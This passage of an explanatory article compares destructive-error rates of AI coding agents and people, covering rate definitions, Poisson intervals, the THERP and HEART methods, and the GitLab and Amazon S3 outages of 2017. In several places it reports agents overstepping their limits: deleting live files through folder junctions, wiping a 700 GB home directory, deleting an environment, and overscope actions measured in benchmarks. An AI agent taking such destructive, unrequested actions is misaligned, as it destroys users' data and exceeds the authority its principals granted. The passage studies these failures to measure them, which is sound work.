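# Error rates of AI agents and of people on computer work, and how to set the human baseline

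## What an error rate is, and what makes two of them comparable

An AI agent is an AI model running in software that lets it take actions over many steps, such as running shell commands or making database calls. Some agents have deleted data that their users wanted to keep, and stories about this can spread widely online. A July 2026 post about an agent deleting files on a Mac had 4.5 million views, according to a blog entry in the AI Incident Database (2026). When such a story spreads, someone replies that people delete files too, but neither the story nor the reply includes an error rate.

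In February 2026 the Financial Times cited anonymous Amazon sources who said that staff using the company's AI coding tools had triggered at least two outages. According to TechTarget, one source said that an agent named Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon acknowledged one outage and attributed it to a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions), which it called "the same issue that could occur with any developer tool" or by hand. The Decoder reports that Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That may be true, but it is a comparison of two error rates, and Amazon gave no figure for either.

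An error rate is the number of errors divided by the exposure, which is the amount of activity in which an error could have happened. Exposure can be counted in actions, tasks, sessions or hours, and the rate means little without the unit. The errors of most concern here are destructive actions, which delete or overwrite data the user wanted to keep.

The numerator of an error rate depends on what counts as one error. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* retells a developer's Reddit post from September 2026 about an agent that ran 11 repair jobs on copies of his files. Ten went smoothly, but in the eleventh the agent cleared out an old test folder containing 614 Windows "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but point somewhere else on the disk. It followed them and deleted 48,218 live files. That is one failure in 11 jobs, or 9%, but about 87% of some 55,550 file deletions were wrong.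 A single misreading of the junctions caused all the wrong deletions, so it makes sense to count them as one error. Even 1 in 11 is not this agent's error rate, because hardly anyone would have heard of the 11 jobs if all of them had gone well.

### Wrong actions, unrequested actions, near misses and losses

An agent takes a wrong action when it is told to delete one test database and deletes the one next to it, and an unrequested action when it is told to fix a failing test and deletes the test. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a benchmark of vague instructions for deploying and running software, scores the two separately for each run. "Wrong target" means that the agent stayed within the right scope but deleted a sibling object it had no authority over. "Overscope" means that it crossed into another owner's area or used a broader command than the job needed, even if that command hit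 the right target. The overstep rate is the fraction of runs with either fault. The benchmark also reports an under-completion rate, the fraction of runs in which the agent neither overstepped nor did the job. Without this second rate, an agent that did nothing would have a perfect record.

Not every unrequested action is an error. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), graders label each action in a transcript as part of the request, necessary collateral, an expansion of scope or a destructive shortcut. They ignore actions the user ordered, and a "yes, go ahead" mid-session widens what the agent may do from then on. Disclosing an action that went further than asked and explaining how to revert it counts in the agent's favour, but only if the action is reversible. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats overeagerness as a problem of authorization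 rather than capability, since an agent can complete its task competently and still do damage along the way. A more capable model therefore won't necessarily have a lower rate of this kind of error.

An error rate also leaves out severity, meaning the size of the loss from one error, including how much people can recover and the effort or expense of recovering it. In August 2026 the developer Sebastien Guillemot lost a 700 GB home directory to an agent that was testing a safeguard against deletions, but he recovered most of his data from version control, session logs and other traces, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. A count of errors scores this as one error, the same as the junction case, even though the deletion in that case also destroyed the repository's stored history.

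So we need a second rate, the harm rate, which is the number of errors that cause a loss before anyone catches or reverses them, divided by exposure. It equals the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that aren't caught or reversed in time. Suppose an agent and a person each make one error in 1,000 tasks. If the person catches nine in ten of their own errors and the agent's user catches half of the agent's, the person's harm rate is 1 in 10,000 and the agent's is 1 in 2,000, five times as high.

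Field data suggest that most agent errors do no lasting damage. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when a developer objected to what the agent had done. They kept 16,118 such episodes, of which 90.50% wasted effort and reduced trust but did no irreversible damage. That percentage is uncertain because a language model assigned the severity labels, and on a sample of 100 episodes it matched the experts' agreed label only 64% of the time. The two experts had agreed with each other on 71% before they conferred.

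One can also weight errors by severity. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, compute risk as the probability that an agent violates a constraint times the expected severity when it does, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. They keep risk out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%. The weights can also hide severe harm, because a high-severity violation counts only four times as much as a low-severity one, while losing a production database can do thousands of times as much harm as botching a minor edit.

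### Why the unit is an agent system

An AI agent's error rate describes a whole agent system, which includes the model, its software, permissions, sandbox (an enclosure that limits what its commands can reach) and approval settings. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of boundary violations by coding agents, found that the same models behaved very differently in different agent frameworks. Rabanser and colleagues used only one framework for each of their two benchmarks and warn that others could give qualitatively different results.

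Guillemot's case shows that a model's name can be a poor description of the system that made an error. He had been working with Claude Fable, but the surrounding software classified the script as risky and switched to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8, which ran the test. The test correctly flagged the home directory as a dangerous target, but the clean-up step afterwards reused the same variable name and deleted the directory. Tom's Hardware speculates that the stronger model might have detected the clash, but the switch is part of the system's record whichever model one blames.

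The system around a model also affects the harm rate, even when the model stays the same. After its outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. A reviewer who stops a bad command lowers the harm rate. The same applies to people, since even a careless engineer cannot drop a table with read-only access.

### How the unit of exposure can reverse a ranking

Here is a hypothetical, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

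| | Agent | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per hour | 100 | 2 |
| Errors per task | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Hours per error | 100 | 500 |

The agent is ten times better per task and five times worse per hour. Both statements are correct, and they serve different decisions.

Errors per task is the more useful rate for someone with a fixed amount of work to assign. If there are 10,000 records to migrate, the agent will make about one error and the person about ten. Someone responsible for a running system, who must decide how often to take backups or how many people to keep on call, needs errors per hour. Over 1,000 hours, the agent makes about ten errors and the person two. The agent also does 50 times as much work in those hours, but that is an advantage only if somebody wanted the extra work done.

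Errors per session is a useful rate for a user deciding whether to start an agent with full access and no recent backup. Errors per action is useful for someone deciding which commands should need approval, but harmless actions easily dilute it. An agent that reads a hundred files for every one it deletes will look very safe per action, even if many of its deletions are mistakes. For destructive errors, it is better to divide by the number of deletions and overwrites, since reading a file can't destroy it.

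### Small counts and zero counts

Destructive actions are rare enough that a study may record only a handful, which makes the estimated rate imprecise. Researchers usually model such counts with the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur in a given exposure when they happen independently and at a steady average rate. If the expected number is μ, the probability of exactly k events is e^(−μ) μ^k / k!.

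To get a 95% interval from an observed count, one looks for two values of μ. The lower limit is the value at which that many events or more would turn up only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the value at which that many or fewer would turn up only 2.5% of the time. McGill University's *Confidence limits for the expectation* tabulates the answers:

| Events observed | Lower limit | Upper limit |
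|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 3.69 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 5.57 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 7.22 |
| 6 | 2.20 | 13.06 |
| 14 | 7.65 | 23.49 |
| 30 | 20.24 | 42.83 |

Dividing both limits by the exposure gives limits on the rate. StatsDirect's *Poisson Rate Confidence Interval* uses the example of 14 events in 400 person-years, a rate of 0.035 per person-year. The limits in the table put the true rate between about 0.019 and 0.059. McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* shows that these intervals are conservative, containing the true value more than 95% of the time.

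Suppose the rates in the hypothetical came from one observed error on each side. The agent's true rate could then be anywhere from about 1 in 400,000 tasks to 1 in 1,800, and the person's from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. These ranges overlap so much that the data give little evidence of a tenfold advantage per task. If the two had equal rates and made two errors between them, at least one would fall in the person's 1,000 tasks about 17% of the time by chance. More events reduce the uncertainty, but slowly. *exactci* (Fay, 2026) compares 2 events in 17,877 units of exposure with 10 in 20,000. The second rate is about four and a half times the first, yet the exact test gives a p-value of 0.042, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

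A count of zero still carries information. If each of n independent trials has probability p of going wrong, the probability that none does is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that remains compatible with a clean record, at the 95% level, is the one that makes this probability equal to 0.05. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, solves for it by taking natural logarithms:

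(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · log(1 − p) = log(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because log(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. This is the rule of three: no events in n trials gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. (The table has 3.69 for zero events because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% in the upper tail, and the rule of three leaves the whole 5% there.)

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule for n above 30, though even at n = 20 it gives an upper bound of 15%, close to the exact 14%. They were writing for surgeons who claimed zero complications from keyhole operations. None of the published series they checked had a vascular injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, yet the upper bounds on the rate of such injuries ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of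 the series.

The same arithmetic applies to agents. A user who has seen 300 sessions without an error can rule out an error rate above 1 in 100 sessions, but not one much lower. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 tasks takes 30,000 tasks without an error. At the speeds in the hypothetical, the agent needs 300 hours to do that many and the person needs 15,000, which is more than seven years of full-time work. This is partly why human baselines for rare errors are hard to get.

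Both tools assume independent events, and that assumption holds less well for agents than for people. A common-cause failure is one fault that produces errors in many places at once, such as a bad clean-up routine that every copy of an agent shares. Ten thousand clean runs of near-identical tasks provide little evidence about the one folder layout that triggers the fault. Entering the 48,218 deleted files into the Poisson formula would give a narrow interval around a meaningless number, because the deletions were not independent events.

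### Conditions for a fair comparison

The human baseline is the error or harm rate of a stated group of people doing the same work as the agent system under stated conditions. More generally, the comparator is the person, team or tool we compare the agent system with. The agent system's rate and the comparator's rate are comparable only if five things match.

1. The mix of tasks. Errors differ with the setting even among agents: Tang and colleagues found that violations of a developer's explicit constraints made up 49% of the episodes in command-line sessions and 32% of those in code editors. If a team gives its agents the throwaway scripts and its senior engineers the database migrations, the raw rates mostly measure that division of labour.

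2. The permissions and instructions. When the designers of *Overeager Coding Agents* removed from the prompt a declaration of what the agent had authority to do, the share of runs in which Claude Code overstepped rose from 0.0% to 17.1% on otherwise matching scenarios. A person who has heard "leave production alone" is no baseline for an agent that has not, and the reverse holds too.

3. The definition of an error. On system tasks in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, agents left unrequested test and draft scripts behind in up to 79% of runs. Whoever counts those as errors must also count every scratch file a programmer forgets. Filtering matters as well. The first pass by Tang and colleagues flagged 29,896 episodes and the second threw out nearly half, so the same logs yield either 1.45 or 0.78 episodes per session.

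4. The chance to notice and undo. Both sides need the same backups, the same version control and the same reviewers. Speed is harder to equalize. O'Reilly's *When an agent deletes the production database* points out that a person making the same mistake would make it much more slowly and might realize part way through, whereas the junction deletion was over in less than two minutes. Slowing the agent down for the sake of the comparison would remove a real difference between the two, so speed should stay in the harm rate.

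5. The completeness of counting. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, has them ask of any zero how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. An agent's log can record every command, while a person who deletes the wrong folder and quietly restores it may leave no trace in any survey. Tang and colleagues' count has a similar gap, since it leaves out every error that a developer fixed without complaint. Public reports are worse still, because the reporting probability (the chance that an error becomes publicly known) is usually unknown and may differ between agents and people. Drug regulators face the same difficulty with side effects that doctors and patients report on their own initiative, and their guidance, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, advises against using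 such reports to work out how frequent a side effect is.

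## Human error rates from reliability engineering, data entry and spreadsheets

Engineers use human reliability analysis to estimate how often people make errors in nuclear plants, railways and air traffic systems. Its basic measure is the human error probability, which Kishani and Asadi (2018), in *Modeling Impact of Human Errors on the Data Unavailability and Data Loss*, define as the number of errors observed divided by the number of opportunities for error.

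Kishani and Asadi conclude from figures published by NASA, the US nuclear regulator and Eurocontrol (the European air traffic organisation) that the probability of human error usually lies between 0.001 and 0.1, and between 0.001 and 0.01 for most safety-critical and business systems. They wanted the figure to model what happens when a technician replacing a failed disk in an array pulls out a healthy one by mistake. If the array can survive only one missing disk, all its data becomes unavailable. Someone who notices the mistake can restore access by putting the healthy disk back, but the data is lost if that disk is damaged first.

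Kishani and Asadi simulated how technicians' errors affect data loss in disk storage, using several assumed error probabilities. An error probability of 0.1 could raise data loss about tenfold, while a spare disk that takes over automatically could cut the effects of human error about a hundredfold. The rate of harm in this model therefore depends at least as much on the equipment as on the technician.

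They started from a very wide range of error probabilities. They expect a data centre with millions of disks to have at least one disk failure an hour, and infer that its technicians will make several errors a day. With 24 replacements a day, that is right if the probability of an error is 0.1 per replacement, which gives 2.4 errors a day. A probability of 0.001 gives one error in six weeks.

A more familiar statistic is the share of accidents that people cause. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates from 50% to 90%, depending on the industry. These percentages aren't error rates, because the denominator is the number of accidents, not the number of opportunities for error. If a plant bought more reliable pumps, the human share of its accidents would rise even if its staff made errors at the same rate as before.

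### THERP: adding up the steps of a job

Alan Swain and H. E. Guttmann set out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) in 1983, in Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. A companion volume, Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, divides the work into twelve stages, beginning with a visit to the plant. The calculation itself goes roughly like this:

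1. The analyst breaks the job into steps and lists the errors a person could make at each one.
2. The analyst draws a tree in which every step branches into success or failure.
3. Each failure branch gets a nominal probability from the handbook's tables, which the analyst adjusts for circumstances such as stress and experience.
4. The analyst raises the probability of a later failure if an earlier failure makes it more likely. This is dependence.
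5. The analyst allows for recovery, the chance that somebody notices the error and corrects it in time.

Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of that sequence of events, and adding the probabilities of all the branches that end in failure gives the probability that the job fails.

Suppose a person is deleting an old directory from a server. They pick the directory from a list and then type its path into a delete command, and each step goes wrong with probability 0.003. (The probabilities in this example are invented, not taken from the handbook.) The chance that at least one step goes wrong is 1 − 0.997², or about 0.006. The person rereads the command before pressing Enter. If they read it as though for the first time and miss a wrong path one time in ten, the probability of an uncaught error is about 0.0006.

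But these aren't fresh eyes. Someone who believes that the wrong directory is the old one will reread the command and find nothing amiss. THERP deals with this by replacing k, the probability that the later step would fail on its own, with a higher value. There are five levels of dependence, and Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, set out the formulas. Here they are with k = 0.1:

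| Dependence | Formula | Chance that the check misses the error | Chance of an uncaught error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.10 | 0.0006 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 0.145 | 0.0009 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 0.23 | 0.0014 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 0.55 | 0.0033 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.0060 |

The error rate is 0.006 in every row. The last column gives the harm rate, assuming every uncaught error destroys something the person wanted. Under high dependence, rereading one's own command catches less than half of the errors. A colleague who checks the command without having heard the explanation for it may be closer to the top of the table.

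Yang and Park point out that Swain and Guttmann gave no documented basis for the weights of 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 in these formulas. Swain and Guttmann recommended revising the weights when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Yang and Park tried to estimate dependence from an experiment in which student operators started up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, the estimated degree of dependence ranged from 20% to 100%, on a scale where THERP's "high" is 50%. Each estimate rests on 12 to 16 trials, only one or two of which had failures in both actions, so I wouldn't read much into the individual numbers.

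The database includes students because professional operators hardly ever made errors on the simplified simulator. It covers only 36 professionals and 36 students. Estimating the rate of an error that a professional makes once in a thousand tries would take far more attempts.

In a preliminary result, dependence between two actions was higher when they involved different kinds of mental work, such as diagnosing something and then acting on it. Yang and Park suggest that these are phases of one continuous task. Deciding that a directory is obsolete and then deleting it fits that description, and an error in the decision would lead directly to a wrong deletion.

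The tabulated probabilities have a similar weakness, since most are extrapolations, according to Bell and Swain, from tasks outside nuclear plants that seemed to demand similar behaviour. Each has bounds meant to cover roughly the 5th to the 95th percentile. These bounds are based on judgment and are not statistical confidence limits, so they shouldn't be read like the Poisson intervals in the previous section, which are calculated from a count. Bell and Swain tell analysts to use better data whenever they can find it.

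### HEART: one nominal value and a list of multipliers

THERP takes a lot of work, so J. C. Williams proposed a quicker method in 1985, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART). *Human reliability analysis*, an HPOG briefing note for the oil and gas industry, explains that methods of this kind rest on the principles that any task has some probability of failure even under the best achievable conditions, and that worse conditions increase it.

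With HEART, the analyst first lists the tasks that make up the job and then decides which of nine generic task types each one belongs to. Each type has a nominal error probability. Then the analyst goes through a list of 38 error-producing conditions and picks out those that apply. Each condition has a multiplier, which is the most it could raise the error probability. Since a condition is rarely present at full strength, the analyst also judges what proportion of the effect applies, from 0 to 1. The formula is

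error probability = nominal value × the product, over all conditions, of [(multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1]

A proportion of 0 makes the bracket equal to 1, so the condition has no effect, and a proportion of 1 applies the full multiplier. Any result above 1 counts as 1.

Suppose the person clearing old directories is now under time pressure, but follows a written procedure and does some checking. If we treat the whole clean-up as one task, the nominal value is 0.003. A shortage of time for detecting and correcting errors has a multiplier of 11, and we judge that 20% of it applies. Having no obvious way to reverse an action has a multiplier of 8, and we apply 10% of it because most of the directories are backed up.

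Time pressure: (11 − 1) × 0.2 + 1 = 3

Irreversibility: (8 − 1) × 0.1 + 1 = 1.7

Error probability: 0.003 × 3 × 1.7 = 0.0153

That is about one error in 65 clean-ups. The table keeps both conditions and changes only the task type. The nominal values are taken from *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART* (Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues, 2021), which reprints them, and we have shortened the descriptions.

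| Type | Task | Nominal value | With both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Totally unfamiliar, done fast with no idea of the consequences | 0.55 | 1 |
| B | Changing or restoring a system's state in a single attempt, with no supervision or procedures | 0.26 | 1 |
| C | Complex, needing much understanding and skill | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| D | Fairly simple, done fast or with little attention | 0.09 | 0.46 |
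| E | Routine, rapid and well practised, needing little skill | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| F | Changing or restoring a system's state by a procedure, with some checking | 0.003 | 0.0153 |
| G | Completely familiar, done several times an hour by trained and motivated people with time to correct errors | 0.0004 | 0.0020 |
| H | Responding to a system's commands with an automated supervisor interpreting its state | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |
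| M | Anything that fits no other description | 0.03 | 0.15 |

An analyst could defend classing this job as type F, B or E, but the predicted error rate ranges from 1.5% for type F to 100% for type B. Type B fits fairly well, because many people clear out directories with no written procedure and nobody watching. But its nominal value is 87 times that of type F, and with our two conditions the formula predicts that the person will fail every time, which does not happen in practice. Type E is also defensible, because the job is routine and quick, and it gives one error in ten.

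The proportions also affect the result, though less. Doubling both of them raises the type F result from 0.0153 to 0.036, and applying both conditions at full strength raises it to 0.264. Adding a condition can have a similar effect. HEART has a multiplier of 8 for a mismatch between the operator's picture of the system and the designer's, which fairly describes someone who mistakes a link to live files for an ordinary folder. At half strength, it would multiply our result by 4.5, to 0.069. In a standard teaching example with an inexperienced plant operator, five adverse conditions, including low morale and a misjudged risk, raise the same nominal value of 0.003 to 0.27.

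The formula also treats the conditions as independent, although they often occur together. For example, people in a hurry skip checks, and HEART has one multiplier for the hurry and another for the missing check. An analyst who applies both may count part of the same effect twice.

Having no time to correct an error and no means of undoing it explain why an error would do damage, but it's less obvious that they make people choose the wrong directory. A HEART probability that includes these conditions therefore seems to fall somewhere between an error rate and a harm rate. Comparing it with an agent's raw error rate would make the person look worse than they are.

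### Where the multipliers come from

Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, checked the multipliers against thirty years of research. They assessed about 25,000 papers and kept the 180 that had usable error counts, at least ten participants per condition and participants representative of working people. They judged 32 of the 38 conditions fit for purpose, revised six and added two.

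Bell and Williams kept a condition if new evidence supported it or if they found no new evidence against it, so some of the 32 conditions are untested. They set each multiplier by estimating the worst case from how the data clustered, and used expert judgment about outliers. Williams invented the method, and his firm paid for part of the review.

Some of the evidence also comes from tasks very different from the work that HEART users assess. Bell and Williams raised the multiplier for each additional team member from 1.03 to 1.2. The only new study they found looked at driving tests, where candidates were 1.29 times as likely to fail with another person in the car. They say the condition needs more research.

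Still, the review helps define "a person" in a human baseline. Time pressure makes an error about 11 times as likely, and boredom about 1.4 times. The two new conditions are distraction, with a multiplier of up to 4, and time of day. People are most reliable at around four in the afternoon and least reliable at around three in the morning, when they make about 2.4 times as many errors. Every 24 hours without sleep adds another 20%. Anyone who quotes a human error rate should say what conditions it applies to, because a developer clearing directories after lunch is a different comparator from an on-call engineer who has been up all night.

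### How accurate the estimates are

In the best-known test of these methods, from the 1990s, Barry Kirwan and his colleagues had assessors use THERP, HEART and a related method, JHEDI, to estimate error probabilities whose true values were known. *Estimating the impact of label design*, which applies HEART to the labelling of medicines, reports that the estimates overall correlated significantly with the true values. Precision ranged from 60% to 87% and averaged 72%, and the highest figure for HEART was about 77%.

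Precision in such exercises usually means the share of estimates within a factor of ten of the true value. That standard may be good enough for finding the weak points of a power plant, where the analyst wants to know whether the probability of an error is one in ten or one in ten thousand. It is poorly suited to deciding whether an agent makes half as many errors as a person. Even if our estimate of 0.0153 were within a factor of ten, the true probability could be anywhere from 0.0015 to 0.15, and on average more than a quarter of the estimates in Kirwan's exercise were off by more than a factor of ten.

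Bell and Williams also mention later validation studies, which found that HEART results broadly correlate with known data and give insights equivalent to those of more complicated methods. A correlation means that assessors can tell a risky task from a safe one, but their probabilities may still be wrong, since estimates that were all fifty times too high could still correlate perfectly with the data.

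Different THERP analysts have also produced very different probabilities for the same task. When analysts have no table to start from, they can disagree even more. Eurocontrol brought pilots, air traffic controllers and ground staff together to estimate the probabilities of errors during a landing approach, such as selecting the wrong runway. For the six errors in the published extract, the highest estimate was 10 to 55 times the lowest. The group couldn't agree, so the organisers took a geometric mean.

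Much of the disagreement in HEART comes from the proportions. Aghaei and colleagues imagine asking two experts how much "operator overload" affects an electrician applying for a permit to work. One expert has a doctorate and 14 years as a power engineering consultant, and the other has a master's degree and six years as a safety auditor. HEART gives the analyst no way to decide how far to trust either of them. Aghaei and colleagues propose asking each expert how confident they are and weighting the answers accordingly, and they cite about ten earlier proposals for better ways to combine expert opinions in HEART. These methods may well produce better averages, but none adds a count of errors that people actually made, which is what HEART lacks most.

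In one of the newest reviews, Xiao and colleagues also name scarce high-quality data and continued reliance on expert judgment among the field's main obstacles. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has developed a newer family of methods, IDHEAS, and has a separate project to strengthen their basis in data. But THERP's dependence formulas were still in use in July 2026, when Yang and Park presented their attempt to update them.

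I trust the methods more for comparing conditions than for estimating absolute rates. In our example, time pressure tripled the error probability, and would have done so for any task type (as long as the result stayed below 1). A manager deciding whether to give people more time can therefore use that ratio without choosing between types B and F. A baseline for an agent requires an absolute rate, which depends on that choice.

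### Typing and spreadsheets

Data entry and spreadsheet work are closer to an agent's work than reactor start-ups are, and they show how errors per item turn into errors per job. Bell and Williams list a study of data-entry errors in radiotherapy among the published uses of HEART. The figures below are predictions from the HEART table, not counts of actual errors. Direct counts also exist for both kinds of work, including Raymond Panko's research on spreadsheets, and are better evidence where the task matches.

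Typing values into a form looks like type E, with 0.02 errors per task. If each field is a task, a clerk who fills in 1,000 fields will make about 20 errors. If the clerk is as skilled and motivated as type G requires, the prediction drops to 0.4 errors. The choice of type again makes a large difference, here a factor of 50.

The classic remedy is double entry, in which two people type the same records separately and software flags every field where they differ. An error goes undetected only if both people type the same wrong value. If each person gets 0.02 of fields wrong, independently of the other, both will be wrong in 0.0004 of fields, or 1 in 2,500. The rate of undetected errors is at most this, since the software also flags fields where the two wrong values differ.

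In double entry, both typists read the same form, so if a handwritten 7 looks like a 1, both may type a 1. Under THERP's formula for low dependence, the probability that the second typist errs where the first did rises from 0.02 to 0.069. Both then go wrong in about 1 field in 725, more than three times as often as if their errors were independent. Double entry protects well against typing slips but hardly at all against errors that come from the form itself.

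Some typing errors are easy to catch without a second typist. Aghaei and colleagues' copy of the HEART table gives a lower bound of 0.07 for type E, which is above the nominal value of 0.02, evidently because a zero was left out. Checking that each lower bound is below its nominal value would have caught this error, but no check of this kind would catch 0.003 mistyped as 0.005.

In spreadsheets, what matters is how small error rates accumulate. If each formula is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that a sheet with n formulas contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a sheet with 200 formulas:

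| Errors per formula | Sheets with at least one error |
|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 8% |
| 0.003 | 45% |
| 0.02 | 98% |

So "nearly all large spreadsheets contain errors" and "people get 98% of formulas right" can describe the same people. A writer can make human work look worse by quoting the share of spreadsheets with errors, or better by quoting the share of correct formulas. Agent error rates can be reported just as selectively, per session or per command.

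The formula assumes that errors are independent, but in spreadsheets they often aren't. Someone who copies a bad formula down 200 rows produces 200 wrong cells but has made only one error, as in the junction deletion.

### How much applies to work at a terminal

According to Bell and Swain, THERP's probabilities assume a plant that is operating normally, with optimal stress and management controls that are about average for the industry. They also assume licensed, qualified staff who have spent at least six months in their present jobs. A developer working alone at a terminal with administrator rights may meet only the six-month condition. This suggests that control-room figures are too low for terminal work, though a developer can test a command on a copy first, which a reactor operator can't.

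A more basic problem is that the tables cover some kinds of error much better than others. Psychologists distinguish slips, in which a person carries out a sound plan wrongly, from mistakes, in which the plan itself is wrong. According to Bell and Swain, most of the handbook's probabilities are for actions that follow rules, and there is relatively little information on errors of interpretation or decision-making. They also say that analysts only occasionally consider whether an operator might do something outside the procedure. In the terms of the previous section, the tables have a good deal on wrong actions and almost nothing on unrequested ones. For example, THERP has no obvious human rate to compare with how often agents delete a test they were told to fix.

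*Human Behaviour as an aspect of Cyber Security Assurance* (2016) proposes using HEART for computer security tasks, and argues that this should be fairly easy because the method assesses the task and the person rather than the technical process. It also warns that HEART may be too narrow, and that an assessment has to include the combined effect of people doing many tasks. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* urges the whole field to shift its focus from individual errors to the failures of whole systems, which fits the decision to measure agent systems rather than models.

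A rough check also suggests treating our HEART result with caution. At 0.0153 errors per clean-up, a person who did 20 clean-ups a week would get one wrong about every three weeks. If each error destroyed something important, people would soon stop clearing directories that way. Perhaps most of the errors are harmless because the directory was empty or fully backed up, perhaps people catch them, or perhaps 0.003 is too high a starting point for this job. These three explanations imply very different harm rates, and we can't tell from HEART which is right.

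For routine work, a reasonable first guess is that people make about 0.001 to 0.01 errors per opportunity, though this range is a poor guide to how often they lose data. By the rule of three, an agent would have to complete more than 3,000 clean-ups without an error to show that it errs less often than a person whose error rate is 0.001, the low end of that range. Those clean-ups would have to be on the same kind of directories the person handles.

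## How often people delete the wrong data: GitLab, Amazon S3 and surveys of data loss

Records of real losses can show how often people actually make the errors that the methods in the previous section predict. Some of the most detailed are the postmortems companies publish after serious accidents. Two well-known postmortems describe accidents that happened four weeks apart in early 2017.

### GitLab, 31 January 2017

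GitLab runs a website where programmers store code and track their work. In 2017 the site's database ran on two servers. The primary, db1, handled all the traffic, and the secondary, db2, held a constantly updated copy in case db1 failed. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains how an engineer deleted the data on db1 while trying to repair the copy on db2.

That evening, spam and a background job overloaded the database. The job was deleting the account of a GitLab employee whom a troll had reported for abuse. The copy on db2 fell so far behind that the engineers had to rebuild it by emptying its data directory and running a program to copy everything over from db1. One of them emptied the directory, but the program seemed to hang. It was waiting for db1, as it normally does, but neither GitLab's instructions nor the official documentation made this clear. After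 several other fixes failed, an engineer suspected that the earlier attempts had left files behind and tried to wipe db2's directory again, but ran the command on db1 by mistake.

He noticed within a second or two and stopped it. By then, according to GitLab's first notice of the incident, only about 4.5 GB of some 300 GB was left. A person may take longer than an agent to decide on a deletion, but once the command starts, it runs at the speed of the machine. O'Reilly's argument that people make such mistakes more slowly than agents, and so might catch them part way, therefore applies poorly to this case.

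This was a wrong action rather than an unrequested one, as the first section defines those terms. The repair required wiping a directory, and the same step had been correct on db2 earlier that evening.

GitLab had several kinds of backup, and nearly all of them failed:

- The daily database backup didn't exist. The backup program was a version for PostgreSQL 9.2 (PostgreSQL is the database software), while the database ran 9.6, so the program stopped with an error every time. It sent warnings by email, but the mail server rejected them because they lacked a required signature.
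- GitLab had never switched on snapshots of whole disks for its database servers, because it assumed that the other backups were enough.
- The copy on db2 was gone, since the engineers had wiped it to rebuild it.

This left the snapshots that GitLab used to load its test system. The scheduled one was almost 24 hours old, but the engineer who deleted the database had happened to take another by hand about six hours earlier, for an unrelated test. GitLab restored the site from that one. Copying it back took around 18 hours because the test system used cheap, slow disks.

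GitLab lost about six hours of database changes, which it estimated at 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The code was on other servers and survived. Without the snapshot, the same error would have destroyed almost a full day of data, so the severity depended partly on luck.

GitLab analysed the causes by asking "why?" repeatedly. It traced the deleted directory back through a manual, poorly documented repair procedure and the overload to the troll's report. It traced the slow recovery back to the fact that nobody was responsible for testing the backups. GitLab's planned changes included command prompts that show more clearly which server the user is on, hourly snapshots, automatic backup tests and a named owner for data durability. It chose not to focus on blocking dangerous commands, because a safer delete command would not protect against disk corruption or the many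 other ways to lose data.

### Amazon S3, 28 February 2017

S3 is the file storage service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), and many websites and other AWS services depend on it. On the morning of the accident, S3 staff were investigating a slow billing system, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region*. At 9:37, an authorized employee following an established procedure ran a command to take a few servers out of service. The employee entered one of the inputs incorrectly, and the command removed far more servers than intended.

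Some of these servers supported the index that records where every stored object in the region is, and others supported the system that allocates space for new objects. Both systems lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart, which AWS had not done in its larger regions for many years. S3 had grown a great deal since then, and the restart and its safety checks took longer than expected. Customers could read files again from 12:26, and the service was back to normal at 13:54, a little over four hours after the command. AWS couldn't update its public status page for the first two hours because the page's controls depended on S3.

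AWS blamed the tool, which let staff remove too much capacity too quickly. It made the tool slower and added a check that stops anyone from taking a system below its minimum capacity. It also began auditing its other tools to make sure they had similar checks, and brought forward a plan to split the index into smaller parts.

AWS removed servers and mentions no lost data, so this wasn't a destructive action in the sense used here. It does show that a small slip can have very large effects when the tool has no limits.

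### Why two accidents don't give a rate

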